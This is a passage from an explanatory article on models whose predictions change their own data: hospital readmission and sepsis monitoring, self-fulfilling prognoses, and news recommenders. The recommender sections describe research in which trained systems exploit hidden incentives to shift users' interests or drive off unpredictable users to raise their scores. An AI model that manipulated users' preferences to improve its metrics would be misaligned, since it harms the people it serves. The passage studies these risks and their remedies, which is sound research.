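A more basic limit is that the experiment measured only immediate effects. It assumed that the arrangement of one search does not affect what the same person does in the next, which is reasonable for small exchanges that nobody notices. CheckerBoard needs the opposite assumption, because it can only detect a prediction's effect on items that arrive later. If a lower ranking leads a website to close, or months of one kind of result change what people search for, an experiment that draws a new arrangement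 for every search will not detect the effect. Both groups of searches come from the same people and the same web, so a slow effect reaches them equally and cancels out in the comparison, just as an exogenous shift would.

To measure slow effects, a company would have to keep each group of users on the same version for months, and separate the groups if users influence one another. A lender could do this by using slightly different models in different regions. The differences would have to be small enough to be fair to applicants and large enough to show up in the default rate. The lender might not know whether they were large enough until the loans came due.

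## A hospital risk model whose warnings change patient care

A readmission model flags patients it predicts will be readmitted within 30 days, and staff prevent some of these readmissions by following up with the patients. In the hospital's records, a warning that prevented a readmission looks the same as a false alarm.

Suppose the model flags 100 patients, each with a 40% chance of readmission without further care. Staff arrange a follow-up appointment for 80 of them, which halves their risk. Of these 80 patients, 16 are readmitted, as are 8 of the other 20. The observed readmission rate is 24%, so the model now seems to overestimate the risk, although neither the model nor the patients have changed.

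Follow-up prevented 16 readmissions, but the model may account for fewer of them. If staff followed up 30 of every 100 such patients before the model was introduced, 34 of the 100 would have been readmitted under that practice (6 of the 30 and 28 of the other 70). By the counterfactual test, with the old practice as the alternative policy, the model prevented 10 readmissions.

### What retraining would teach

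Suppose the hospital flags anyone with a predicted risk above 30%, and engineers retrain the model on the new records without including data on who had follow-up. The new model gives these patients a risk of 24%, so the hospital stops flagging them. If follow-up then stops, 40 in 100 come back. The next retraining restores the warnings, and the cycle can start again, as it did with the bank's debt counseling.

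An outside change could produce the same records. In a mild winter with few infections, the risk might fall to 24% for everyone, with or without follow-up. Retraining would then be the right response, at least until the next bad winter.

The hospital can tell these explanations apart if it has a record of who had follow-up, but not from the overall rate alone. If follow-up is the cause, 20% of the patients who had it come back, compared with 40% of those who didn't. If the mild winter is the cause, about 24% of each group comes back. This comparison works only if the two groups were otherwise alike, which they often aren't, because clinicians choose whom to treat.

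### Monitoring what would have happened

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) works out how to monitor a readmission model under these conditions. It defines two potential outcomes for each patient. Y(1) is whether the patient would be readmitted after a follow-up appointment, and Y(0) is whether the patient would be readmitted without one. The model predicts both outcomes, but the hospital observes only one of them.

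Hospitals often judge a model by two measures. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of predicted readmissions that occur, and negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of patients predicted to stay out of hospital who do so. The causal versions use potential outcomes. For patients without follow-up,

causal PPV = P(Y(0) = 1 | the model predicts readmission without follow-up)

causal NPV = P(Y(0) = 0 | the model predicts no readmission without follow-up)

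Two more measures use Y(1) in the same way. In the example, if a risk above 30% counts as a predicted readmission, the causal PPV without follow-up is 40%, no matter how many patients the staff treat.

Feng and colleagues note that when clinicians treat the patients rated as high-risk, the observed PPV is too low and the observed NPV too high. A hospital that monitors these values may therefore get a false alarm about a good model or be slow to notice that a model has worsened.

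#### Inverse propensity weights

To estimate a causal PPV, the analyst can count the patients who got the relevant treatment and give more weight to those who were unlikely to get it. Each patient's weight is 1 divided by their probability of getting that treatment (the propensity). In the example, flagged patients had a 20% chance of going without follow-up, so each one who went without it counts five times. Eight of them were readmitted, which gives the correct figure of 8 × 5 = 40 readmissions per 100 patients.

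The weights matter more when clinicians treat some kinds of patient more often than others. Suppose that 50 of the 100 flagged patients are frail, with a 60% risk without follow-up, and the other 50 are sturdier, with a 20% risk. Staff follow up 45 of the frail patients and 35 of the sturdier ones. Of the remaining 5 frail and 15 sturdier patients, 3 from each group come back, so the raw rate without follow-up is 6 in 20, or 30%. The frail patients had a 10% chance of going without follow-up and the sturdier ones 30%, so the weighted count is 3/0.1 + 3/0.3 = 40, which again matches the number expected to come back if staff followed up none of the 100.

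This calculation requires two assumptions:

- **Positivity:** every kind of patient has some chance of getting each treatment. If staff followed up all 50 frail patients, no outcomes would show how frail patients do without follow-up, and no weight could make up for that.
- **Conditional exchangeability:** among patients with the same recorded features, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would do under either option. If nurses could see who was frail but did not record it, the analyst would have to give all 20 untreated patients the same weight of 5. The estimate would be 30%, and the model would wrongly seem to exaggerate.

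The hospital can satisfy both assumptions by randomizing follow-up with known probabilities. Unlike CheckerBoard detection, this varies only the care, not the predictions. Without randomization, the analyst has to estimate the propensities in a preliminary phase, when staff are already using the model, and then watch for changes in staff behavior. No test on the records can confirm exchangeability. The more accurate the model is, the more likely positivity is to fail, because staff have less reason to depart from the model's advice.

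#### CUSUM charts

Monitoring also requires a way to distinguish a real decline from chance variation. Feng and colleagues use a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which adds up small shortfalls as patients arrive. Suppose the hospital wants a PPV of at least 38%. An ordinary CUSUM chart adds 0.38 for each flagged patient who stays out of hospital and subtracts 0.62 for each one who is readmitted. If the true PPV is 38%, the sum has no trend. The chart shows the largest sum over all possible starting dates, so a long good period can't cancel out a recent decline. It raises an alarm when this value crosses a limit set to keep false alarms rare.

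With 24 readmissions per 100 flagged patients, the ordinary chart rises by 14 for every 100 patients (76 × 0.38 − 24 × 0.62) and eventually gives a false alarm. On the weighted chart, every flagged patient adds 0.38 and each readmission without follow-up subtracts 5. The weighted chart therefore changes by 38 − 40 = −2 per 100 patients and does not trend upward. If a mild winter had lowered the risk without follow-up to 24%, the weighted chart would also have risen by 14 (38 − 24). A rise in only the ordinary chart therefore suggests that treatment is the cause.

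Weighting makes the estimate noisier because the estimate depends on the few patients who went without follow-up. In this example, its variance is 7.7 times what it would be if the hospital could observe Y(0) for everyone, so the chart would need nearly eight times as many patients for the same precision.

A weighted alarm may still be caused by the model rather than by a change outside the hospital. Feng and colleagues list other ways a model can affect its own data. For example, emergency doctors may be more willing to readmit someone the model previously rated high-risk, or patients may leave a hospital because they distrust its software. Weighting for follow-up does not remove these self-induced effects.

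#### Three criteria

Feng and colleagues compare three standards that a monitor could enforce. The loosest requires the average causal PPV and NPV to stay above set thresholds. A stricter one requires this in each of several chosen subgroups, since a decline among older patients, say, may not show in the average. The strictest concerns calibration, meaning the match between predicted and actual risks. It requires that predictions not be overconfident for any kind of patient x under either treatment a:

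s × (f(x, a) − P(Y(a) = 1 | x)) ≤ δ

Here f is the predicted risk, s is +1 if the prediction is above 50% and −1 if it is below, and δ is a tolerance. With δ = 0.02, patients with a predicted risk of 80% must have a true risk of at least 78%, and patients with a predicted risk of 30% must have a true risk of at most 32%.

A chart for this last criterion needs no inverse weights because it compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the treatment the patient got. In the first example, the model should predict 20% with follow-up and 40% without. Of the 80 patients with follow-up, 16 were readmitted, as were 8 of the 20 without, so both predictions match the outcomes. The chart doesn't require positivity either. If all frail patients have follow-up, it doesn't test the predictions for frail patients without it. It still requires exchangeability unless the hospital randomizes treatment.

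This chart is harder to interpret because an alarm may mean either that the model has become worse or that it was never well calibrated for some small group.

### The simulation

Feng and colleagues compared these monitors on simulated patients with two features. They trained a model on 5,000 of the patients and then kept it fixed. In an observational version, simulated clinicians closely followed the model's recommendations. In an interventional version, the researchers randomized follow-up with probabilities that favored the recommended option less strongly. For instance, if the model predicted that follow-up would lower a patient's risk by 30 points, the patient had an 86% chance of getting it in the observational version and 65% in the interventional one.

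At step 500, the relation between patients' features and their outcomes changed. The shift affected either outcomes with follow-up or outcomes without it. It applied to all patients, a subgroup of 40% that the monitors tracked, or a subgroup of 35% that did not match any group they tracked. The shift was 10 or 20 percentage points, which made 12 settings in total. The researchers set each causal chart's limit to allow a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 steps.

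Feng and colleagues describe the shift as an increase in risk, but their formula raises risks below 50% and lowers risks above 50%. The shift therefore makes a well-calibrated model overconfident at both ends of the scale.

The naive monitor, which ignored the reasons for treatment, was erratic. It was the fastest when the shift affected everyone, but only because the observed PPV had already dropped when the model came into use. In other settings it was among the slowest, so a hospital that tried it on one example could easily misjudge it.

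Among the monitors that corrected for treatment, the calibration criterion consistently detected the shift best, and its lead tended to be larger when the shift was smaller or affected fewer patients. The test suited it, because the shift produced exactly the overconfidence that this criterion is designed to detect. But two other choices favored the PPV and NPV monitors. The researchers gave them more lenient alarm limits than those criteria would normally have, and assumed that errors in the estimated propensities were negligible.

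Randomizing treatment helped only when the shift affected outcomes with follow-up. Most simulated patients in the observational version got no follow-up, so randomization gave it to more patients and produced more evidence about its outcomes. When the shift affected outcomes without follow-up, randomization slowed detection by removing patients from the affected group. This pattern reflects an odd feature of the simulation, whose outcome formula made follow-up raise the risk of readmission for about 54% of patients. In a hospital that follows up most flagged patients, randomization would be more useful for finding changes in the risk without follow-up.

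Randomization also made the inverse weights less extreme, so it tended to help the PPV and NPV monitors more than the calibration monitor, which doesn't use those weights. Feng and colleagues conclude that checking calibration on ordinary, non-randomized records is reasonable in this case. The hospital then needs no trial or preliminary phase, but the records must include clinicians' reasons for arranging follow-up.

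### A sepsis model when Covid arrived

Hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model in early 2020 had a clearer case of outside change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives the figures behind the jump in alerts described earlier, for weeks counted from the first Covid case:

| Days from first Covid case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
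|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert had been steady at 9% or 10% for eight weeks before the first case. Part of the later rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the patients who stayed away were probably healthier than those who remained. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9.4% to 14.4% by day 21. The remaining 6.2 points, which brought the share to 20.5%, came from 410 additional alerts a day.

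The evidence for an outside cause is strong, even though no hospital ran an experiment. Alerts had been steady until the pandemic, which would have changed who was in hospital with or without Epic's model. The model could also have caused a smaller part of the rise, for instance if staff responded to alerts by taking more measurements and so recorded more abnormal values for the model to score. The University of Michigan's decision to pause alerts could have provided a rough check. If the model kept scoring patients during the pause and the scores stayed high, staff responses to alerts were not sustaining the rise.

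The study did not measure the model's accuracy, and some of the additional alerts may have been correct because more patients were seriously ill. Michigan did not need to settle this before acting, because nurses had reported too many alerts, and even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time. The usual responses to a sepsis alert were also designed for bacterial infections, so they may not have suited Covid patients.

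Pausing the readmission model because of its low observed PPV would have been a mistake. If the pause had ended all follow-up, 16 more of every 100 flagged patients would have been readmitted.

Epic has since updated its sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The updated model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model still had a low PPV and produced many alerts. The study recommends that each hospital test the model locally. If a hospital does so while staff act on the alerts, the results could have the same bias as the readmission figures, to the extent that early treatment prevents what the hospital would have recorded as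 sepsis.

### Predictions that confirm themselves

Fybish and Susnjak contrast the readmission model with one that predicts death. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment from patients with a poor prognosis, more of those patients die and the predictions look accurate, so monitoring can favor a harmful model.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the better prognosis, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital no longer gives it to the patients who would benefit.

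Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumors and a 60% chance of surviving six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumors and a 40% chance with radiotherapy, but 20% without it. When everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.60. After the hospital starts using the model, 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumors die within six months, and a monitoring chart would show the AUC rising to 0.71. The AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart, which makes it easier to rank patients correctly.

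Whether a rise in AUC is good or bad depends on how the hospital treated patients before and whom it treats now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every combination for a simple setting with two groups of patients:

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
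| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the top row, and a readmission model introduced where no patients previously received follow-up belongs in the bottom row, where a falling AUC is a sign of success. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated results for a range of plausible treatment effects and found that a harmful model's AUC could rise by more than 0.1 without any extreme treatment effect.

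The table assumes that only the treatment policy has changed. If a new virus arrived in the same month, it could also raise or lower the AUC, and the table would lead to the wrong conclusion. The researchers recommend using the table only to judge in retrospect whether a model that hospitals adopted without proper evaluation has done harm.

#### Why good calibration is a bad sign

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also consider a model that is well calibrated on the old records and stays well calibrated after doctors start using it to choose treatments. They prove that, for every group of patients, either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome. So if the model had improved anyone's care, some of its predictions would have become wrong.

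Calibration can reveal harm that AUC does not. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, but only 20% survived. The readmission model predicted a 40% readmission rate, but the actual rate was 24%. Both models are now miscalibrated, but outcomes were worse than predicted for the radiotherapy patients and better than predicted for the readmission patients. If nothing in the environment has changed, the direction of the error shows whether the new policy did harm or good.

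Retraining would erase this signal. A radiotherapy model trained on the new records would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, the hospital would keep withholding radiotherapy from them, and about 20% would survive. The model would be stable and accurate on its own data. Inverse weighting could not uncover the harm in those records, because no patient with a fast-growing tumor would have received radiotherapy, so positivity would fail completely.

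Such a policy can also hide improvements in the outside world. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model used to decide who may have ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital refuses ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10%, which excludes patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. Their survival may worsen because they never get the treatment. If ECMO improves enough to help them, the hospital's records won't show it.

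*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients who were treated despite a poor prediction. Inverse weighting would count these patients most heavily, and only their records show what the treatment withheld from the others can do. If there are no such patients, giving the other records less weight can't help.

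A randomized trial is more reliable than either remedy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a random selection of caregivers access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. As in the search experiment, outside changes affect both groups, so they cancel out in the comparison. The trial measures whether patients do better when clinicians can see the predictions, whereas the causal PPV measures whether the predictions are right about a given treatment.

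### What regulators ask hospitals to monitor

Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed guiding principles from the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and a paper on AI from the European Medicines Agency. Both agencies recommend monitoring models after deployment, but mainly for predictive performance. A hospital that monitored only the AUC could withdraw the helpful readmission model and keep the harmful radiotherapy model.

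FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asks how hospitals and manufacturers measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It attributes drift to changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and infrastructure, and adds that user behavior and workflow can also matter. It does not separate changes the device causes from changes that would have happened anyway. For example, a change in "clinical practice" could come from a new national guideline or from doctors acting on the device's warnings. The request comes closest to this distinction when it asks how patterns of use and interactions with users affect a device's performance over time.

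FDA scientists know this distinction, since five of the ten researchers behind the readmission study worked at the agency, though the paper notes that its views are not the FDA's. The request for comment was neither a binding rule nor final guidance, and the distinction has yet to appear in either for monitoring AI devices. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime was still unfinished in October 2026, and that the agency has made completing it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year. A separate FDA discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers monitoring, among other topics, and was open for comment until October 19, 2026.

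The FDA has also contracted ECRI, a nonprofit that works on health care safety, to monitor how AI devices perform in real use, as ECRI (2026) announced on December 3, 2026. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help develop a way of measuring performance over time. Data from many hospitals could help separate the two causes if some hospitals don't use the device, or start using it at different times. A change that also appears where the device is absent probably wasn't caused by the device. To detect the kind of error in the readmission example, the hospitals would also have to record what staff did after each warning.

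ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to decide, before introducing a device, who has the authority to override it or take it out of use. Whoever has that authority will need to know both how accurate the warnings were and what happened to patients afterward.

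## A news recommender that gains by changing its users

A news recommender predicts which articles a user will click and puts the most likely ones at the top of the page. Its accuracy can rise because it has learned users' interests better. It can also rise because users have become easier to predict, for instance if their interests have narrowed or readers with unusual tastes have left. Krueger and colleagues regard the second way as a form of cheating, because the developers wanted better predictions about the readers they had.

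The readmission model's warnings changed patients' care, which lowered the model's measured accuracy. A recommender's score, however, can improve when its users change. It therefore matters both whether a system causes a shift and whether training rewards it for doing so.

### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would raise the system's score. The incentive is revealed to a learning algorithm if the algorithm, with enough capacity and experience, would learn the behavior more often than by chance. Otherwise, the incentive is hidden. A system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

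If some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others, a news recommender has an incentive to drive the rest away. The incentive stays hidden if the training algorithm adjusts the recommender only according to whether its latest prediction was right, because a reader's departure affects later predictions. Another algorithm might reveal the incentive, but the recommender could still fail to pursue it if working out which articles drive people away is too hard.

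Developers can therefore depend on an incentive staying hidden without knowing it exists. If they switch training methods, the system's behavior may change even though the score has not. Krueger and colleagues wrote two "unit tests", small artificial tasks, to find out which training methods reveal such incentives.

#### A prediction test

At each step, the learner guesses two random numbers, and its loss is the total squared error. Both numbers have a mean of zero, so the best guess for each is zero. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the learner's previous guess for the second number was above 0.5. In that case the first number is exactly zero.

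With σ² = 1, guessing zero for both numbers gives an expected loss of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. A learner that always guesses just over 0.5 for the second number has an expected loss of 1.25 on that number and, from the next step on, no loss on the first. Guessing this way raises its expected loss by 0.25 now and lowers it by 1 later.

Ordinary gradient descent passes this test because it moves each guess in the direction that reduces the current error, without accounting for the effect on the next step. For the second number, that direction is toward zero on average.

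Population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel, often fails. After each interval of a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues ranked the learners by their loss on the last step of each interval. A learner whose guess for the second number has drifted above 0.5 will probably have a low loss by then, so PBT copies it. The developers still measure squared error, but they now select learners partly for having made the task easier.

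#### A game against one's past self

In the other test, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which its opponent is its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a whole point in the next. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −1/2. But the researchers set the learning algorithm to maximize only the current reward, so the agent should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure here because it means the agent is giving up current reward to improve its own future circumstances, which a short-sighted agent should have no reason to do.

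Agents passed when trained without PBT but often failed when trained with it, especially in large populations with short intervals. One reason is that PBT can select for results over a longer period than the agent's own training covers. When the researchers replaced PBT with a reinforcement-learning algorithm that added up rewards over each interval, agents failed only if the interval was longer than one step.

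PBT failed even with one-step intervals, so cooperation must have another cause. Suppose five agents all cooperate and earn 0, and after every round PBT replaces the worst agent with a copy of the best. If one agent switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 and PBT copies its policy to a second agent. In the next round the second agent earns 1/2, because it cooperated in the previous round, while the original defector earns −1/2. A round later both defectors earn −1/2, less than the cooperators' 0, and PBT begins to replace them with cooperators. An agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated before, so its current reward includes the benefit of its earlier choice.

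Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the reward from each action, can fail for a similar reason. If both previous moves were equally common, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But an agent that mostly repeats its last move mostly receives 0 for continued cooperation and −1/2 for continued defection, so its estimates can favor cooperation. In 3 of the 5 runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time.

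In a larger set of runs, 10 of 30 failed. Failures occurred only when the researchers gave the agent an invented memory of defecting and earning −1/2, and set its previous move to cooperation. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. The Q-learning result is evidence that a supposedly short-sighted method can fail, but not that it often does.

### Context swapping and short horizons

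Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, trains several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates then raises the score of the rival that takes over its copy, so PBT no longer favors the cooperator. If there are more copies than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round.

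In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly its level in training without PBT. The main exception was a population of 10 agents with one-step intervals, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented the Q-learning failures.

Context swapping can keep a system short-sighted, but a short-sighted system can still have an incentive to influence people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares two examples. In the first, a system can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. It loses 100 points at the first step, which the user dislikes, and gains 100 at each later step, so influencing the user raises its total only if it plans at least three steps ahead. In the second, clickbait gets more clicks immediately but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A system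 that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

### The simulated recommender

To test PBT in a setting closer to a real product, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the program draws a user, with loyal types appearing more often. A small neural network predicts which article that user will choose and puts it at the top. The user's type then becomes more loyal in proportion to its interest in the top article, and more interested in that kind of article. The change in loyalty causes a covariate shift, because different users arrive, and the change in interests causes a concept shift, because the same type of user makes different choices.

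The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without PBT, in 20 trials. They measured drift in the user base by the KL divergence between the current and initial mix of user types. They measured drift in interests by the cosine distance between each type's current and initial interests, which is zero if the interests are still in the same proportions.

With PBT, accuracy rose faster. The user base and users' interests also changed faster, and their interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically collapsed to a single type of user.

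Faster drift alone would not prove that the recommenders had exploited an incentive. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, which in this simulation narrows their interests whether or not training rewards the narrowing. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same accuracy. With PBT, users' interests shifted more only above about 60% accuracy, and they shifted less at low accuracy. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. The shifts at low accuracy may also have been smaller because PBT recommenders reached any given accuracy sooner, when users had had less time to change.

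The simulation can't show that news recommenders change people, because the researchers built the users' response into it. Each article at the top increases interest in its subject by a fixed amount before rescaling. The result is about the training method, PBT, which produced more change in users who responded this way. It did so only when the initial mix of users was nearly even and loyalty changed faster than interests.

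Context swapping failed here. It slowed learning without PBT and made no significant difference to the drift with PBT. In the unit tests, all copies of the environment follow the same simple rules, so a policy that works well in one works well in the others. The copies of the news service start with the same users but diverge, so a recommender that moves between them keeps encountering users whom other recommenders have changed.

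### Leaving some gains out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change the score instead of the environment. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what one wants for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. Users' preferences are their main example. Ordinary training scores an action a by U(a, Z(a)), where Z(a) is the delicate state that results from the action. A path-specific objective instead uses

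U(a, Z(ā))

where ā is a default action. The action still gets credit for its other effects, but none for gains that come through a change in the delicate state.

Suppose showing a sensational story today raises a reader's chance of clicking on a similar one tomorrow from 30% to 50%. Ordinary long-term training credits the recommender with 0.2 extra expected clicks. The path-specific score uses the 30% chance that would have followed from the default action, so the recommender gets no credit for making the reader more interested.

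An agent with such an objective can still respond to a change that happens for other reasons, even though it has no incentive to cause that change itself. In a small demonstration by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. When the person's position is treated as the delicate state, the agent takes the long path because pushing earns no credit. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short path.

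Farquhar and colleagues then reran the news simulation with users' interests as the delicate state. They left loyalty out because they considered it fair to win loyalty with good service. They tried three defaults: interests that stay fixed, interests that grow slightly stronger by a set rule, and interests as they would develop under random recommendations. All three reduced the drift in interests without much loss of accuracy, and the random default did slightly better. Context swapping looked effective at first but ended with more drift than ordinary training, because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

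Users' interests drifted in every version, even when the recommender picked articles at random, because the simulated users always come to like what they are shown. Removing an incentive therefore doesn't remove a self-induced shift. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm, and they know of no general way to prove this. For example, if the stories that interest a reader most also radicalize that reader, a recommender will radicalize the reader even with no incentive to do so.

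Beyond a single step, experiments also can't determine the path-specific score without further assumptions, because the score combines the results of one action with the preferences that would have followed from another. A simulator can calculate both, but a company would first need one that predicts how real readers change.

### Estimating where users' tastes would have gone

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed that developers train such a simulator on past clicks. The model estimates a user's current tastes from their history, predicts their next choice, adds that choice to the history and repeats the process. Developers can then forecast how tastes would change under a new recommender before releasing it.

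The researchers used the forecasts to judge the items that users chose in three ways: by users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the "natural" tastes they would have had under random recommendations. If a recommender has moved people far from their natural tastes, its items will score well on the first measure and badly on the third. For simulated users whose preferences the researchers knew exactly, the totals were:

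| Judged by | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement got the most engagement, but users would on balance have disliked the items it recommended if their tastes had developed naturally. The penalized version was trained on the sum of all three measures. It scored far better when judged by users' initial and natural tastes, but got about 30% less engagement.

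In practice, developers would have to rely on the learned model, which overestimated how well the most manipulative recommender did. For that recommender, trained on the model without a penalty, the estimated sum of the three measures was 7.17, and the true sum was 3.36. For the penalized one, the estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52, and the estimates still ranked the two correctly. But these users followed rules that the researchers had chosen, including one that made them click more predictably when they held certain tastes, so the size of the error for real users is unknown.

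The penalty also differs from a path-specific objective because it rewards a recommender for staying close to users' initial and natural tastes. Krueger and colleagues warn that giving a system no incentive to change people's preferences is not the same as giving it an incentive to preserve them, and they often prefer the former. A reader who changes her mind because of a good article has not been harmed, but the penalty can count her change against the recommender.

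### The objection that no baseline is neutral

Both methods need a default, and critics can object that none is neutral. A random feed may bore people or show them things they would never have looked for. A chronological feed favors whoever posts most often. Having no recommender would send readers to other sites, which have their own recommenders.

A neutral baseline might not be a good one either. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for systems that can change people's preferences, and all eight had flaws. A system that optimizes for natural preferences doesn't try to help people develop better preferences than they would have without it, which would be a strange limit for a teaching program. If the objective forbids any departure from the natural course, doing nothing is often the only option. Their own proposal allows influence if every version of the person, changed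 or unchanged, would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. That too can rule out everything but inaction when the versions disagree.

Choosing a baseline therefore involves a value judgment, but researchers can still test a claim with a stated baseline by experiment. This is difficult in practice because users in the baseline condition may still show the effects of the old recommender.

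A field experiment on the social network X demonstrates this. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Of those who were switched, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on political attitudes.

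Someone who tested X's algorithm only by switching it off would have concluded that it had no influence. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts also appear in a chronological feed. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) similarly notes that temporarily changing a feed does not undo the network of accounts that earlier recommendations helped to build. The two groups on X had chosen their original feeds, so they may also have differed in personality. The result persisted when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics.

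### What happens on real platforms

The experiment on X is good evidence of a self-induced shift, but not evidence that training rewarded the algorithm for changing opinions. Engagement rose when the algorithm was on, but that could be because the posts were more entertaining. No one measured whether users whose opinions had changed became easier to predict or clicked more.

Other experiments have found small effects or none. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to rerank the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months. They compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarization, meaning hostility toward the other party relative to one's own, by 0.027 standard deviations. Use of X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while use of Facebook fell by 0.37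 and Reddit by 0.2. If polarized users were always more profitable, use should have fallen on all three platforms, so the incentive to polarize may differ between them. But people may also have spent more time on X simply because they liked the new posts.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, participants chose five videos on a site resembling YouTube. Changing the recommendations altered what they watched but had little effect on their political attitudes. The researchers do not rule out effects from longer exposure, which an incentive to invest in future clicks would produce.

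Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, ran four automated accounts on YouTube itself. All four watched the same 60 videos from a real user's history. One then watched that user's next 60 videos, while the others picked from the recommendations by a fixed rule. The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material on average, and the difference was largest for users who watched the most far-right videos. This is evidence against the idea that YouTube pushes people toward extremes. But an automated account has no tastes that could change, so the experiment measures only what YouTube offers to someone with a given history. Earlier recommendations may have influenced that history.

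All these studies changed what individuals saw on a platform that otherwise stayed the same. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking may also affect attitudes indirectly, by changing what people post. An experiment that reranks a few users' feeds will miss this effect, because the people writing the posts are still responding to the platform's usual ranking.

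*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closest to testing the incentive. It reports experiments in which rankings updated as participants made choices. A ranking that was personalized and rewarded engagement led to more polarization than a neutral one. Because the two features changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much the reward for engagement contributed.

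#### New tastes or newly discovered ones

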